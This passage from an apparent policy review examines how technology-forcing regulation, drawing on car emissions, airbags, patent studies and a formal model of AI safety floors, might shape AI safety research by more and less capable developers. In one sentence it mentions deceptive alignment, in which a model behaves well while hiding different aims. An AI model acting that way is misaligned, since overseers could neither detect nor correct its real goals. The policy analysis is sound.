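If the outsider has a one-in-four chance of success, the firm's expected gain from succeeding is −1 with no delay, 0.5 with a delay of half the period and 2 with a delay of the whole period. If the outsider's chance is three in four, the firm's gains for the same three delays are 5, 3.5 and 2. A longer delay therefore encourages the firm when the outsider is likely to fail and discourages it when the outsider is likely to succeed, but it always reduces the outsider's gain.

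Heyes summarises his result as longer delays tending to encourage research by the regulated industry and discourage research by outsiders. His formal results are less definite about the industry. A delay leads the outsider to do less research, which also makes the firm less worried about having to pay the outsider, so the firm's own research could rise or fall overall. A delay also does direct harm by keeping pollution higher for longer. Heyes concludes that a slow regulator isn't necessarily incompetent or under the industry's influence.

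The model has only one regulated firm, which is as good at research as the outsider, and everyone has full information. Heyes mentions that in practice the firm might claim its research had failed when it had succeeded. If there were two AI developers, the less capable one would probably depend more on outside suppliers, since it is less likely to find a solution itself. A long delay would give it more time to comply, but would also give suppliers less reason to develop anything for it to buy.

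Heyes also cites evidence that outside engineers tend to be better at designing devices that clean up waste at the end of a process, while polluting firms tend to be better at redesigning the process itself. The same may be true of AI, because an outside firm can sell a filter that screens a model's answers but usually can't change how a developer trains the model. If so, a regulator that tightened its rules quickly might get more filters and fewer changes to training.

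### The case against best-available-technology rules

Ackerman and Stewart make the classic criticism of rules built on existing technology in *Reforming Environmental Law*, an argument they first published in 1985. Many US pollution rules required plants to use the best available control technology unless the cost would shut down the plant or the industry. Ackerman and Stewart accept that these rules can spread established technology, but say they give firms little reason to develop anything better and may even discourage it.

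Ackerman and Stewart give several reasons. Permits to pollute are free, so a plant gains nothing by polluting less than its permit allows. New products and processes face stricter limits than old ones and take a long time to get approved. Regulators also demand more from profitable industries because those industries can afford more, which they call a "soak the rich" approach. An AI regulator that set requirements by what each developer could afford would be lenient towards less capable developers, but would also penalise them for improving.

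These permits usually set limits on how much of each pollutant a plant could release, based on what available technology could achieve, rather than naming a device. Much of the criticism therefore also applies to performance standards that regulators derive from current practice. A mandate to use a technique that nobody has finished developing could force more research than a performance standard that every firm already meets. The amount of research done before the deadline probably depends more on how far the rule goes beyond current practice than on whether it names a technique.

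Ackerman and Stewart would let firms trade pollution permits, so that a firm that found a cheap way to cut pollution could profit by selling the permits it no longer needed. In the US programme to remove lead from gasoline, refiners with high costs bought rights from refiners with lower costs, and three-quarters of all refiners took part. Trading lets a less capable firm pay a more capable one to cut pollution in its place. This works for lead because only the total amount matters, but it would work badly for AI misuse because an attacker could choose the least protected model.

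Ackerman and Stewart cite *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) as a more optimistic view of such rules. The paper distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the spread of existing technology. If most of the danger comes from developers that don't use known safety methods, the regulator may need diffusion most. Wagner's *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* also defends rules based on available technology, partly because an agency can issue them easily.

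The most important reply is that a regulator can't enforce a result it can't measure. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) points out that performance standards require agencies to specify, measure and monitor performance, which is sometimes impossible. Volkswagen evaded its emissions limits for seven years. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) concludes that such regulation works only when someone can ensure that firms perform as required.

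Naming a technique reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ackerman and Stewart cite a government investigation of 921 major air polluters officially listed as complying with their permits. It found that 200 (22 per cent) were in violation, and in one region the figure was 52 per cent. They add that there is no reason to think plants run their control equipment well once it is installed. A regulator that requires a technique still needs evidence that the technique works, and has to check that firms keep using it properly.

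### A mandated test, a mandated safeguard or a safety case

Results are particularly hard to measure in AI safety. A catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year may not happen for a long time even if developers are careless, and a team that fails to break a model's protections hasn't shown that nobody can. Arbel also cites studies finding that scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can appear to have made progress on safety when it has only built a more powerful model.

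*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of specific rules for AI, one of which would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities using a set protocol. A less capable developer could comply without discovering anything, by following the protocol or paying a laboratory to do it. Unless the law also set a pass mark, the developer wouldn't have to make its model safer. With a pass mark, the rule would become a performance standard, and developers would research how to pass that particular test. They would have little reason to look for a more demanding test, since their own models might fail it.

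The other example would require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A regulator could check this from training records. But the effect of this training depends on how well the developer does it and on the model itself, so two developers could both comply even though one's model was much easier to misuse. The developer with the weaker protection would have no legal reason to find out why.

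A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer chooses the methods and evidence, and the regulator decides whether they are convincing. A capable developer can benefit from a better method without waiting for the regulator to name it. A less capable developer can copy a safeguard but still has to show that it works on its own model. Requiring a safety case may therefore lead that developer to do more research than mandating a test or safeguard would, if it can afford to stay in the market.

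The nearest equivalent in other industries is management-based regulation, which requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that it can work when firms differ from one another and results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for AI developers. They also warn that "good management" is ambiguous. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty deciding what makes a good safety case.

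Some evidence suggests that management-based rules work. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants and finds that those under such rules cut their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to reduce pollution at the source. But AI developers can't measure catastrophic risk the way a plant can weigh its toxic releases. The plants may also have adopted methods that were already well known.

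The cost of proving safety could be a serious problem for less capable developers. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg cite a study of US drug regulation, which found that mandatory testing before sale hurt small firms and makers of imitative drugs, while large firms could afford to work with the specialists who ran the trials. US law also gives the company that did the trials a period when only it can rely on the data, after which makers of generic copies can use it too.

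An AI regulator could do something similar by giving the leader exclusive use of its safety evidence for perhaps two years, after which less capable developers could cite that evidence in their own safety cases. This would reward the leader for producing the evidence and later save its rivals money. It would work less well for AI than for drugs, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, whereas a safeguard that works on one AI model may fail on another.

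### Principles first, rules later

Safety cases fit best with what Schuett and colleagues call principle-based regulation, in which the law sets a broad requirement, such as that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure. Rule-based regulation tells developers exactly what to do. Specific rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage developers to tick boxes. Principles adapt better to new knowledge, but they give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. The choice is a matter of degree and can differ by requirement.

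Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. They assume that safety practices are still immature, that advanced AI developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach may be better.

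This sequence could first encourage discovery and then diffusion. As long as the law contains only principles, a capable developer can try different methods, and once some are shown to work, the regulator can require everyone to use them. Less capable developers would bear most of the uncertainty in the early years, when there are few proven methods to copy. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is more plausible for the largest companies than for a developer that would barely break even.

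The sequence also brings back the ratchet effect and the motive to raise rivals' costs, because a safeguard a developer shows the regulator may become compulsory in the next version of the law. The regulator should therefore ask who owns a method and what it would cost other developers before requiring it.

### Rewards for safety research

Arbel argues that the United States should use rewards, partly because mandates have little political support. He also thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good ones: "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." Rewards could help developers find techniques that a later law might require.

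One of Arbel's proposals is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act's credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. It is meant to change what rich companies spend their money on. He notes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent.

For a less capable developer, cost may matter more. In the example, a credit of 44 per cent would cut its cost of reaching level 4 from 16 to just under 9, so it could comply with a standard at that level and stay in the market. The government would pay the other 7, mostly for research the leader had already done. Without a standard, the credit wouldn't be enough to induce this research, because it would still cost the developer almost 9 and wouldn't raise its revenue. A developer with no taxable profits would also need the government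 to pay the credit in cash.

Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more powerful. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in more powerful models, so it would make no sense for them to set up elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything, by relabelling work it already planned to do. Arbel and his co-author, Mirit Eyal, propose audits to prevent this.

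He also suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 per cent for customers who use certified AI systems. In the example, a certified developer could raise its price by about 11 per cent without costing its customers more, which would increase its revenue from 9 to 10. This gain of 1 is far less than the 8 that even the capable developer needs for level 4, unless certification also attracts many customers from uncertified rivals. The certificate would cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding different aims. If no test can reliably detect this, the credit has the same measurement problem as a performance standard.

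Arbel's other proposals include priority in government purchasing, a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard showing who solves recognised safety problems first. He says prestige is hard to fake. But if safety scores rise with general ability, a leaderboard might reward the most powerful model instead of the most careful developer. A prize for being first would also give little incentive to a developer that doesn't expect to win.

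Rewards could still lead to requirements without a new law. Arbel notes that the practices rewards establish could become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. A less capable developer that ignored a free and widely used safety method might then be liable for the harm its model caused.

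## What happened when governments forced technology in other industries?

Most of the models described so far were developed with American carmakers at least partly in mind, so the history of car regulation is a good place to compare them with what firms did. Carmakers had an advantage over AI developers because anyone with the right equipment could measure the result.

### The 1970 car standards

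Before Congress passed the 1970 law, part of the industry thought it had finished its work on pollution. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, who ran emission control at Chrysler, presented a paper to engineers called "We've done the job—What's next?" According to Johnson, Heinen doubted that exhaust did much harm to health, and put the national cost of developing technology for further cuts at $10 billion. He argued particularly against catalytic afterburners, which would treat the exhaust after it left the engine.

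Congress required cuts of about 90 per cent anyway. Lee and colleagues give the limits in grams per mile and the dates on which they finally applied:

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law | Original deadline | Final deadline | Limit at the final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981 | 1.0 |

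The US government first relaxed its car emissions limits in 1973, when it set interim limits for 1975 cars. In 1977, Congress postponed the final limits and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. No federal nitrogen oxide limit as strict as the original took effect before the 1990s.

The original deadlines were all postponed, but carmakers did develop the technology. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the suppliers' trade association, cars met the interim limits by the mid-1970s. They relied mainly on the catalytic converter, a container in the exhaust system whose coating speeds up chemical reactions. The 1975 version turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water.

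Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. They form when combustion is hotter than about 1,600 degrees centigrade, and engineers had spent much of the 1960s making combustion hotter to burn off hydrocarbons. The three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants, reached the market by 1981. It needed a carefully controlled mixture of fuel and air, so carmakers added sensors and eventually computers. It also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst, so the oil industry had to change its product too. An AI developer could face a similar trade-off if training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often also made it refuse harmless ones more often.

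The converter raised carmakers' costs, but not enough to drive them out of business. The EPA estimated the extra cost of a 90 per cent cut in emissions at $746 per vehicle (cited in Lee et al.). Carmakers could pass at least some of that on to customers, because every competitor selling in the United States had to meet the same limits.

Heinen's objection to afterburners shows that engineers already had a fair idea of what the solution might be. For some AI risks, such as a model that hides its real aims, it is much less clear that anyone has a method that only needs further development.

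### Who did the research, and who held back

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, found that carmakers and component suppliers both innovated under US emissions standards. Carmakers at first tried to meet the limits by modifying their engines. Lee and colleagues think the strictness of the limits, especially for nitrogen oxides, made carmakers give up this gradual approach. The carmakers then worked with suppliers such as Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the structures that hold them.

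Suppliers had reason to be wary after what happened in California. The state's first rules followed technology instead of forcing it. The Air & Waste Management Association (2009) reports that independent firms developed four devices, but carmakers used none of them and quickly brought out their own. Many of the independent developers then left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. Heyes's model predicts this result because in it an outside supplier earns nothing if the regulated firm also succeeds. A small company that sells AI safety tools could also be left without buyers if the large developers built their own versions as soon as a law required them.

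Some evidence also suggests that carmakers knew more than they admitted. In 1970 their trade association said that meeting the limits "would simply not be possible". Amano (2016), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, notes that a major manufacturer announced it could meet the new standards two months after the EPA agreed to extend the deadlines. Amano infers that carmakers presumably had the technology already. The timing is suspicious, but carmakers could also have learned a lot in the few years between the 1970 forecast and the announcement.

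The Justice Department had already accused the three major carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in pollution-control equipment, partly through joint research ventures and shared patents. The carmakers settled by accepting a consent decree. If the accusation was right, they were behaving like the industry in Yao's model, whose members choose their research jointly.

Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, explains that from 1969 a decree barred the car industry from sharing research on emissions controls, which created an "information vacuum". The EPA made its own technical assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether carmakers needed more time. The ban made it harder for the leading firms to agree to go slowly, but it also removed one way for weaker firms to benefit from others' research. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off in deciding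 how far to let developers cooperate on safety research.

### How smaller carmakers met the limits

A carmaker's size did not reliably predict whether it could do the research. Honda, which had sold its first car only in 1963, developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a catalytic converter. The engine, called the CVCC, ignited a small amount of rich fuel mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. Honda sold it in the United States from the 1975 model year and licensed the design to larger companies, including Ford.

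So Honda was a small company but a capable developer, at least for this problem. It may have had an easier task than its American rivals, because its cars were small and the limits were set in grams per mile.

American Motors, the smallest of the four main American carmakers, was closer to a less capable developer. It relied on larger competitors for emissions technology. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, Congress made an exception for firms in this position. A manufacturer that had made fewer than 300,000 cars worldwide in 1976 could meet a nitrogen oxide limit of 2.0 grams per mile instead of 1.0 in the 1981 and 1982 model years. The EPA first had to find that the firm depended mainly on technology bought from other manufacturers and lacked the money and technical ability to develop its own.

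This exception is close to the firm-specific standard that Innes and Bial recommend, except that they would give the looser standard to a firm that has tried and failed, whereas Congress gave it to firms that couldn't afford to try. A carmaker that built up its own research department might therefore have lost the exception. This probably didn't affect anyone's plans much, because the exception offered only two years of relief. A permanent exemption for AI developers that buy their safety methods from others would discourage research more.

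Most carmakers probably did some research and adopted some existing technology. Johnson writes that new control systems usually appeared first on expensive models and later spread to cheaper ones. Engineers working on expensive cars had more opportunity to design something new, while others could use parts already available. A company that sold mainly cheap cars could thus meet the limits late in the process without discovering much, though its cars still became cleaner.

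The law was harsher on power plants. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a provision that let a state shut down a plant that couldn't comply, even if compliance wasn't yet technically feasible. By about 1980, according to Johnson, power companies had commercially viable scrubbers that removed around 90 per cent of the sulphur from flue gas. The threat of closure seems to have been credible enough to create a market for scrubbers, but a government can hardly close most of a country's power plants. It could more easily stop an AI developer from releasing its next model while leaving the current one on sale.

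### Why airbags took longer

The US government tried to force two technologies on the same carmakers at the same time, so the two cases make an unusually good comparison. The Department of Transportation wanted airbags under its 1970 rule on protecting car occupants and set a July 1973 deadline for front seats.

General Motors led in airbag technology. It fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for testing in the 1973 model year, then ordered 100,000 sensor systems and began selling airbags as an option. It sold only 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976. Ford preferred an interlock that kept a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seat belts, which regulators had accepted as an alternative in 1971. General Motors stopped offering airbags in 1977 and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule. Airbags became standard equipment only after Chrysler put them in all its American-made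 cars in 1988.

David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the emissions limits in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and compared them with the airbag rule in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007). The later paper argues that how a government implements such a policy has a pronounced effect on the technology that results. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Gerard and Lave's earlier work, the EPA was more credible than the safety agency because it needed an act of Congress to delay its deadlines, while the safety agency could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain by fighting the safety agency.

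This fits Kleit's argument that procedures can commit a regulator. It also shows how a weak commitment can hurt a leader. General Motors had spent money on a method that its rivals would have had to copy or license, but the government accepted a cheaper substitute and then let the deadline slip. A developer that hopes to raise its rivals' costs through a strict AI rule would need some confidence that the regulator won't do the same.

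Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave do not examine the technology itself. Gerard and Lave assume that carmakers could have had both airbags and catalytic converters ready in time, because General Motors sold cars with airbags before it sold any with catalytic converters. But early airbags were controversial because they could hurt occupants who were out of position. If airbags still needed years of work, the delay may have been sensible, and the safety agency's weakness explains less of the difference between the two cases.

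### Counting patents

Historical cases show that firms did research after a rule was introduced, but not that the rule caused it. Several economists have used patents to get better evidence of causation.

Lee and colleagues collected 2,108 US patents on emissions control and 6,357 on car safety that firms applied for between 1968 and 1998. After accounting for the general rate of car patenting, they found that firms patented more safety technology after years when the required equipment cost more. This relationship held for airbags but not for seat belts. They conclude that the airbag rule stimulated invention even though airbags took so long to reach cars. However, their cost measure also rises when carmakers install more airbags because customers want them, so demand may explain some of the relationship.

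For emissions control, they found no significant relationship between cost and patents. They suggest this is because the government added no new limits during most of the 1980s, which make up about 30 per cent of the period, while the equipment remained expensive. Their case for the emissions rules rests instead on timing. Patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s, when new limits were on the way, and peaked one to three years before the limits took effect.

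The timing suggests that the standards had an effect, but other events in those years, including two oil crises, may have contributed. All carmakers selling in the United States faced the limits at the same time, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. Lee and colleagues partly address this by comparing American firms with foreign ones. From 1970 to 1974, American firms patented more than the foreign trend would predict, but in the 1990s they clearly did so only in 1991. The standards thus seem to have spurred American firms more than foreign ones at the beginning, which the researchers take as support for a narrow version of the Porter hypothesis.

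Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, better separate the effect of rules from the effect of other changes over time. They follow 3,646 patent holders from 2000 to 2016, under fuel taxes and limits on fuel use or carbon dioxide. Because firms sell in different countries, they face different mixes of rules in the same year. They estimate each firm's exposure from where it applied for patents before 2000.

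They measure the strictness of a standard by how much the average carmaker must improve each year to meet it on time. In 2009 the EU announced a compulsory limit of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for 2015, when new cars emitted 145.7 grams on average. The required improvement was

(145.7 − 130) / 6 = 2.62 grams per year.

If a standard is voluntary, or the average carmaker already meets it, its strictness is zero. Earlier studies found that such standards didn't lead to more green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think this was partly because the standards were too lax for most of the period to require anything from the average firm.

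In their main estimate, a 10 per cent increase in one plus the strictness measure raises patents on clean cars by almost 2 per cent. For a firm exposed only to the EU market, going from no binding standard to the 2009 one would therefore raise clean patents by about 28 per cent (3.62 to the power 0.19 is about 1.28). A 10 per cent increase in fuel tax raises clean patents by almost 3 per cent. The effect of standards comes from patents on electric and hydrogen vehicles. The researchers found no evidence that standards reduced patents on petrol and diesel engines, so the clean research doesn't seem to have replaced research on those engines.

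Rozendaal and Vollebergh point out that carmakers could have met these standards with existing technology and ordinary engines, so their result is evidence that demanding standards lead to research, but not that carmakers can produce a discovery on demand. Governments also chose which standards to adopt and when, which could bias the result in several ways that the researchers consider. For example, policymakers might have acted because they expected electric cars to improve anyway, though the researchers give reasons to think this was unlikely.

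The study is more informative about suppliers than about weak carmakers. Most of the firms with car patents were component suppliers or research firms, and two of the largest patent holders were Toyota and Bosch, a parts supplier. Firms that had already accumulated clean patents went on to apply for more. This suggests that leaders tend to stay ahead, but it doesn't show whether the standards affected leaders more than laggards. Newcomers also took part, since nearly half the patent holders had no patents before 2000.

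Rozendaal and Vollebergh count only inventions with patent applications in all three of Europe, the United States and Japan. This removes many worthless patents, since few firms would pay for three applications to protect a bad idea. It probably also removes more inventions by small firms than by large ones. Patents also don't cover work to catch up with existing technology, so the count can understate how much a less capable firm spent in response to a rule.

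### When the standard follows the industry

In 1970, engineers were already arguing about whether standards should get stricter as technology improved. Johnson contrasts Heinen, who would have kept the standard where it was, with Phil Myers, an engineering professor who wanted limits to tighten as new devices appeared and became cheaper. Myers was trying to make use of progress, but tightening limits this way also gives firms a reason to hide their progress, since revealing it leads to stricter limits. This is known as the ratchet effect.

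Regulators can also loosen a standard when firms make little progress. California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, adopted in 1990, originally required 2 per cent of the cars that the largest carmakers offered in the state to be emission-free in 1998, rising to 10 per cent by 2003. As Rozendaal and Vollebergh report, carmakers missed the targets, and California relaxed them several times. It lowered the required share and let carmakers count hybrid and natural gas vehicles towards part of it.

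Lee and colleagues still credit the mandate with encouraging the development of electric cars and very clean hybrids. But carmakers learned that they could get a weaker rule by missing the target. They may have missed it because batteries weren't good enough, because they didn't try hard enough, or both, and California couldn't easily tell which. An AI regulator would have even less evidence to judge by if nobody had yet built a working example of the required safety technology.

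California's experience also suggests that the published record probably makes technology-forcing look more successful than it is. Economists tend to study rules that lasted long enough to produce data, so if a legislature repeals a demanding rule before its deadline, few people will count the patents that followed. The 1970 car limits are famous largely because they eventually worked.

Under Japan's Top Runner programme, standards follow performance almost automatically. The government looks at the most efficient product on sale and requires firms to match it by a later date. Amano studied the programme's effect on televisions. The government set the standard around February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012. Firms expected no further round, so they had only one standard to influence. The government also set separate standards for different types of television, which let Amano compare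 markets with different kinds of competition.

The data cover 854 models sold between April 2008 and March 2012, and six firms accounted for about 97 per cent of sales. Amano scored each model's efficiency so that a score of 100 just meets the 2012 standard. The table shows the best score on the market just before the government set the standard and about six months later.

| Type of television | Best score, January 2009 | Best score, July 2009 |
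|---|---|---|
| Large, full high definition, no extra features | 102 | 132 |
| Large, full high definition, one extra feature | 100 | 103 |
| Large, full high definition, two extra features | 102 | 133 |
| Small, lower resolution | 104 | 107 |
| Large, lower resolution | 96 | 96 |

Two of the three full high-definition groups improved by about 30 points within months of the decision. In the third, a model scoring 141 came out that September. The lower-resolution groups hardly changed. Amano attributes this to firms holding back efficient full high-definition models until those models could no longer affect the standard.

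Large full high-definition sets without extra features differed from other models because few suppliers made their panels, so television makers had similar costs. A firm with low costs could hurt its rivals by releasing an efficient model early, but with costs this similar, no firm had much to gain from a strict standard. Amano estimates that the firm with the highest costs of adding efficiency to these sets paid only 5 or 6 times as much per set as the firm with the lowest, compared with roughly 13 times as much for small lower-resolution sets.

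The sales figures support this. In the six months before the government set the standard, lower-resolution sets scoring above 80 made up at most 2 per cent of sales in their groups, although the best models scored around 100. A firm might release such a set to raise the standard even if hardly anyone bought it. Shortly before enforcement began, more of the lower-resolution market was close to the new minimum. Sets scoring below 120 made up between 27 and 48 per cent of lower-resolution sales, compared with 10 per cent or less of full high-definition sales.

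Amano's results fit the theory of rivalry surprisingly well for such a messy market. Firms hold back when they are alike, but a firm with a clear cost advantage reveals its capabilities. However, the results come from only five groups of televisions, and a better backlight that reached expensive sets first could have produced a similar jump in 2009. Amano also calls the cost estimates preliminary, and the paper describes simulations that would separate the two motives but doesn't report their results.

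Amano also assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, so the study examines which models firms choose to sell, not how much research they do. Firms' choices about what to sell still matter for AI safety. If a regulator announced that it would base a standard on the best safety result on the market next February, developers of similar ability might keep their best safeguards out of their products until March. A less capable developer would then face an easier standard, but it would have to wait longer to learn from the leaders.

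Japanese carmakers, by contrast, met their Top Runner standards early. Konishi and Managi report in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?* that firms met the 2001 standards by 2005, five years early. The government set new standards in 2007, firms met those by 2012, three years early, and the government tightened them again in 2013. If the firms had mainly worried that early compliance would lead to tighter standards (the ratchet effect), they would presumably have taken longer. The fine for missing a standard was only about $10,000 per firm, so reputation was probably a stronger motive.

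However, carmakers exploited a loophole. The standard was looser for heavier cars, and in some weight ranges a little extra weight loosened it a lot. Konishi and Managi compared models for which the standard loosened steeply with weight to models for which the slope was gentler, before and after the 2007 change, controlling for how strict each standard was. Where the slope was one unit steeper on their scale, fuel-saving technology improved by 13 to 19 percentage points less. It improved by about 60 per cent over the whole period, so the larger figure is about a third of the total. Cars also became heavier where the slope was steeper.

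An AI rule that was looser for some kinds of model could have a similar effect. If it were looser for models below a certain size, for example, a developer might work on getting a model just under that size instead of making a larger one safe. A less capable developer would save the most by doing so.

### Meeting the test instead of the standard

Volkswagen avoided the research problem in another way. Its defeat devices switched off the nitrogen oxide controls except during the official test.

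Johnson points out that all the technologies that reduce nitrogen oxides somewhat worsen performance or fuel economy, and sees Volkswagen as having put what it believed customers wanted ahead of the law. A safety method that makes an AI model slower or less helpful would tempt a developer to do the same, even if the research had succeeded.

Like Volkswagen, Mitsubishi Motors made its cars look better on paper than they were on the road, inflating the fuel-economy ratings of nearly 20 models over ten years, according to Konishi and Managi. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite evidence that carmakers in the EU made their vehicles perform better in the laboratory than in use, and they treat this kind of gaming as an alternative to innovation. Guo and colleagues model it in much the same way. These cases don't show that the firms that cheat are the less capable ones. Volkswagen was among the largest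 carmakers in the world, and Mitsubishi's false ratings don't reveal how hard it would have been for the company to reach those ratings honestly.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether a standard led to research. A regulator that looked only at Volkswagen's test results would have concluded that its standard had forced the company to build clean diesel cars. Even an honest company might patent a method that works mainly under test conditions.

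Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by driving its cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. They didn't need the company's help, because the pollutant came out of every car on every journey. Someone checking an AI model's safety in use would often be looking for rare events, such as a successful attempt to get help with a weapon, and the people involved would want to hide them.

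## What do formal models of AI regulation predict?

To answer the question for AI, a model would need developers who know their own capability better than the regulator does and who choose how much safety research to do. It would also need a regulator that revises the standard after seeing the first results. No model of AI regulation with all of these features has been found. Yao's model comes closest, but it is about cars. Puller's model adds rivalry but assumes that the regulator has full information. The answer for AI therefore has to be pieced together from models that each omit something important.

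### A developer and the firm that builds on its model

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model an AI product that two firms make in turn. A general-purpose developer, such as a company that trains a large language model, moves first and brings the technology to safety level *x*. A specialist, such as a company that turns the model into a medical screening tool, then raises the level to *y*. Revenue is *ry*, so customers pay more for a safer product. The firms have already agreed that the developer gets a share δ of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Their profits are:

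- Developer: δ*ry* − c₀*x*²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)*ry* − c₁(*y* − *x*)²

The regulator can set a safety floor for either firm or for both. The floors are performance standards, and the penalties for missing them are strict enough that neither firm does. Either firm can opt out, but then both earn nothing.

In the paper's main example, *r*, c₀ and c₁ are equal. We can set all three to 16 to avoid awkward fractions, and assume the firms share revenue equally.

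| Floor on the developer | Floor on the specialist | Developer's level (*x*) | Final safety (*y*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 3.04 | 0.73 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 6.63 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, safety falls to that level. The developer knows the specialist will reach 0.49 regardless, so it can stop doing safety work, losing a little revenue but saving all of its safety costs. The specialist has to do all the safety work and barely breaks even.

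In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Safety falls to the level of the floor, which makes the product up to a quarter less safe. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. The range is narrower when the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue. If it gets a fifth, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both firms get some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires.

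The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but the firms might renegotiate it once they know the rule. In one version, they choose the split that maximises their combined profit. With a floor of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

A floor can only backfire in this way if it is below the level of safety the product would reach without regulation. A technology-forcing standard is above that level by definition, but a single floor often covers many products and may be above that level for only some of them. In another example in the paper, one developer supplies three specialists, and a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone reduces safety in two of the three markets. A rule could therefore force the makers of the least safe products to do research while letting the developer do less for the others.

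A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety. At a floor of 1, the developer does just enough work to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes zero profit. The unregulated developer earns more than twice what it did before.

### Why floors on both firms can help both

With a floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation, and both firms earn 4 instead of 3. They don't choose these levels on their own because each firm pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue it brings in. Each would like the other to do more. But even if they agreed to these levels, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 when its turn came, and the developer has no way to stop it.

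In this model, safety floors slightly above the unregulated levels always help both firms. Without regulation, each firm invests in safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns the firm. Requiring slightly more therefore costs each firm almost nothing, while each gains a share of the revenue from the other's extra work. Laufer and colleagues describe the rule as a commitment device for the firms and suggest that this might be why some companies ask for regulation. This motive differs from raising rivals' costs, because the firm wants the rule to bind its partner, and the partner benefits too.

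The firms' gains disappear if the floors are too strict. With floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each firm earns 3, the same as without regulation, but the product is three times as safe. With floors of 1 and 2, both firms only break even, and any higher floors in the same proportion would make them abandon the product. In this example, a regulator could therefore demand a lot of new safety work before either firm was worse off than with no rule.

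That depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, *r* would be zero and neither firm would do any safety work, with or without a floor, because neither would earn anything by staying in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes one reason they might pay. Downstream firms bear costs when a model is unsafe, so a provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. Competition between the downstream firms generally leads to more investment in safety. But in both formal models, customers have no reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, which is the focus of many proposed AI rules.

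Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which firms can invest in performance as well as safety. They solved 49,686 cases with different floors and revenue splits, and again found that floors backfire when they are slightly too low and apply mainly to the specialist. Regulation can also affect which firm does the safety work. If only the specialist faces a floor, the developer invests in performance alone and leaves safety to the specialist. If only the developer faces a floor and working on both is expensive, the developer works on safety and the specialist on performance. When work on either safety or performance makes the other cheaper, firms exceed the floor, much as Porter and van der Linde would predict.

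The specialist is the weaker party in this model because the developer moves first. It is not a less capable developer, since it has the same costs as the developer in the main example. It is also the developer's customer, not its rival, so the developer has no reason to drive it out of business.

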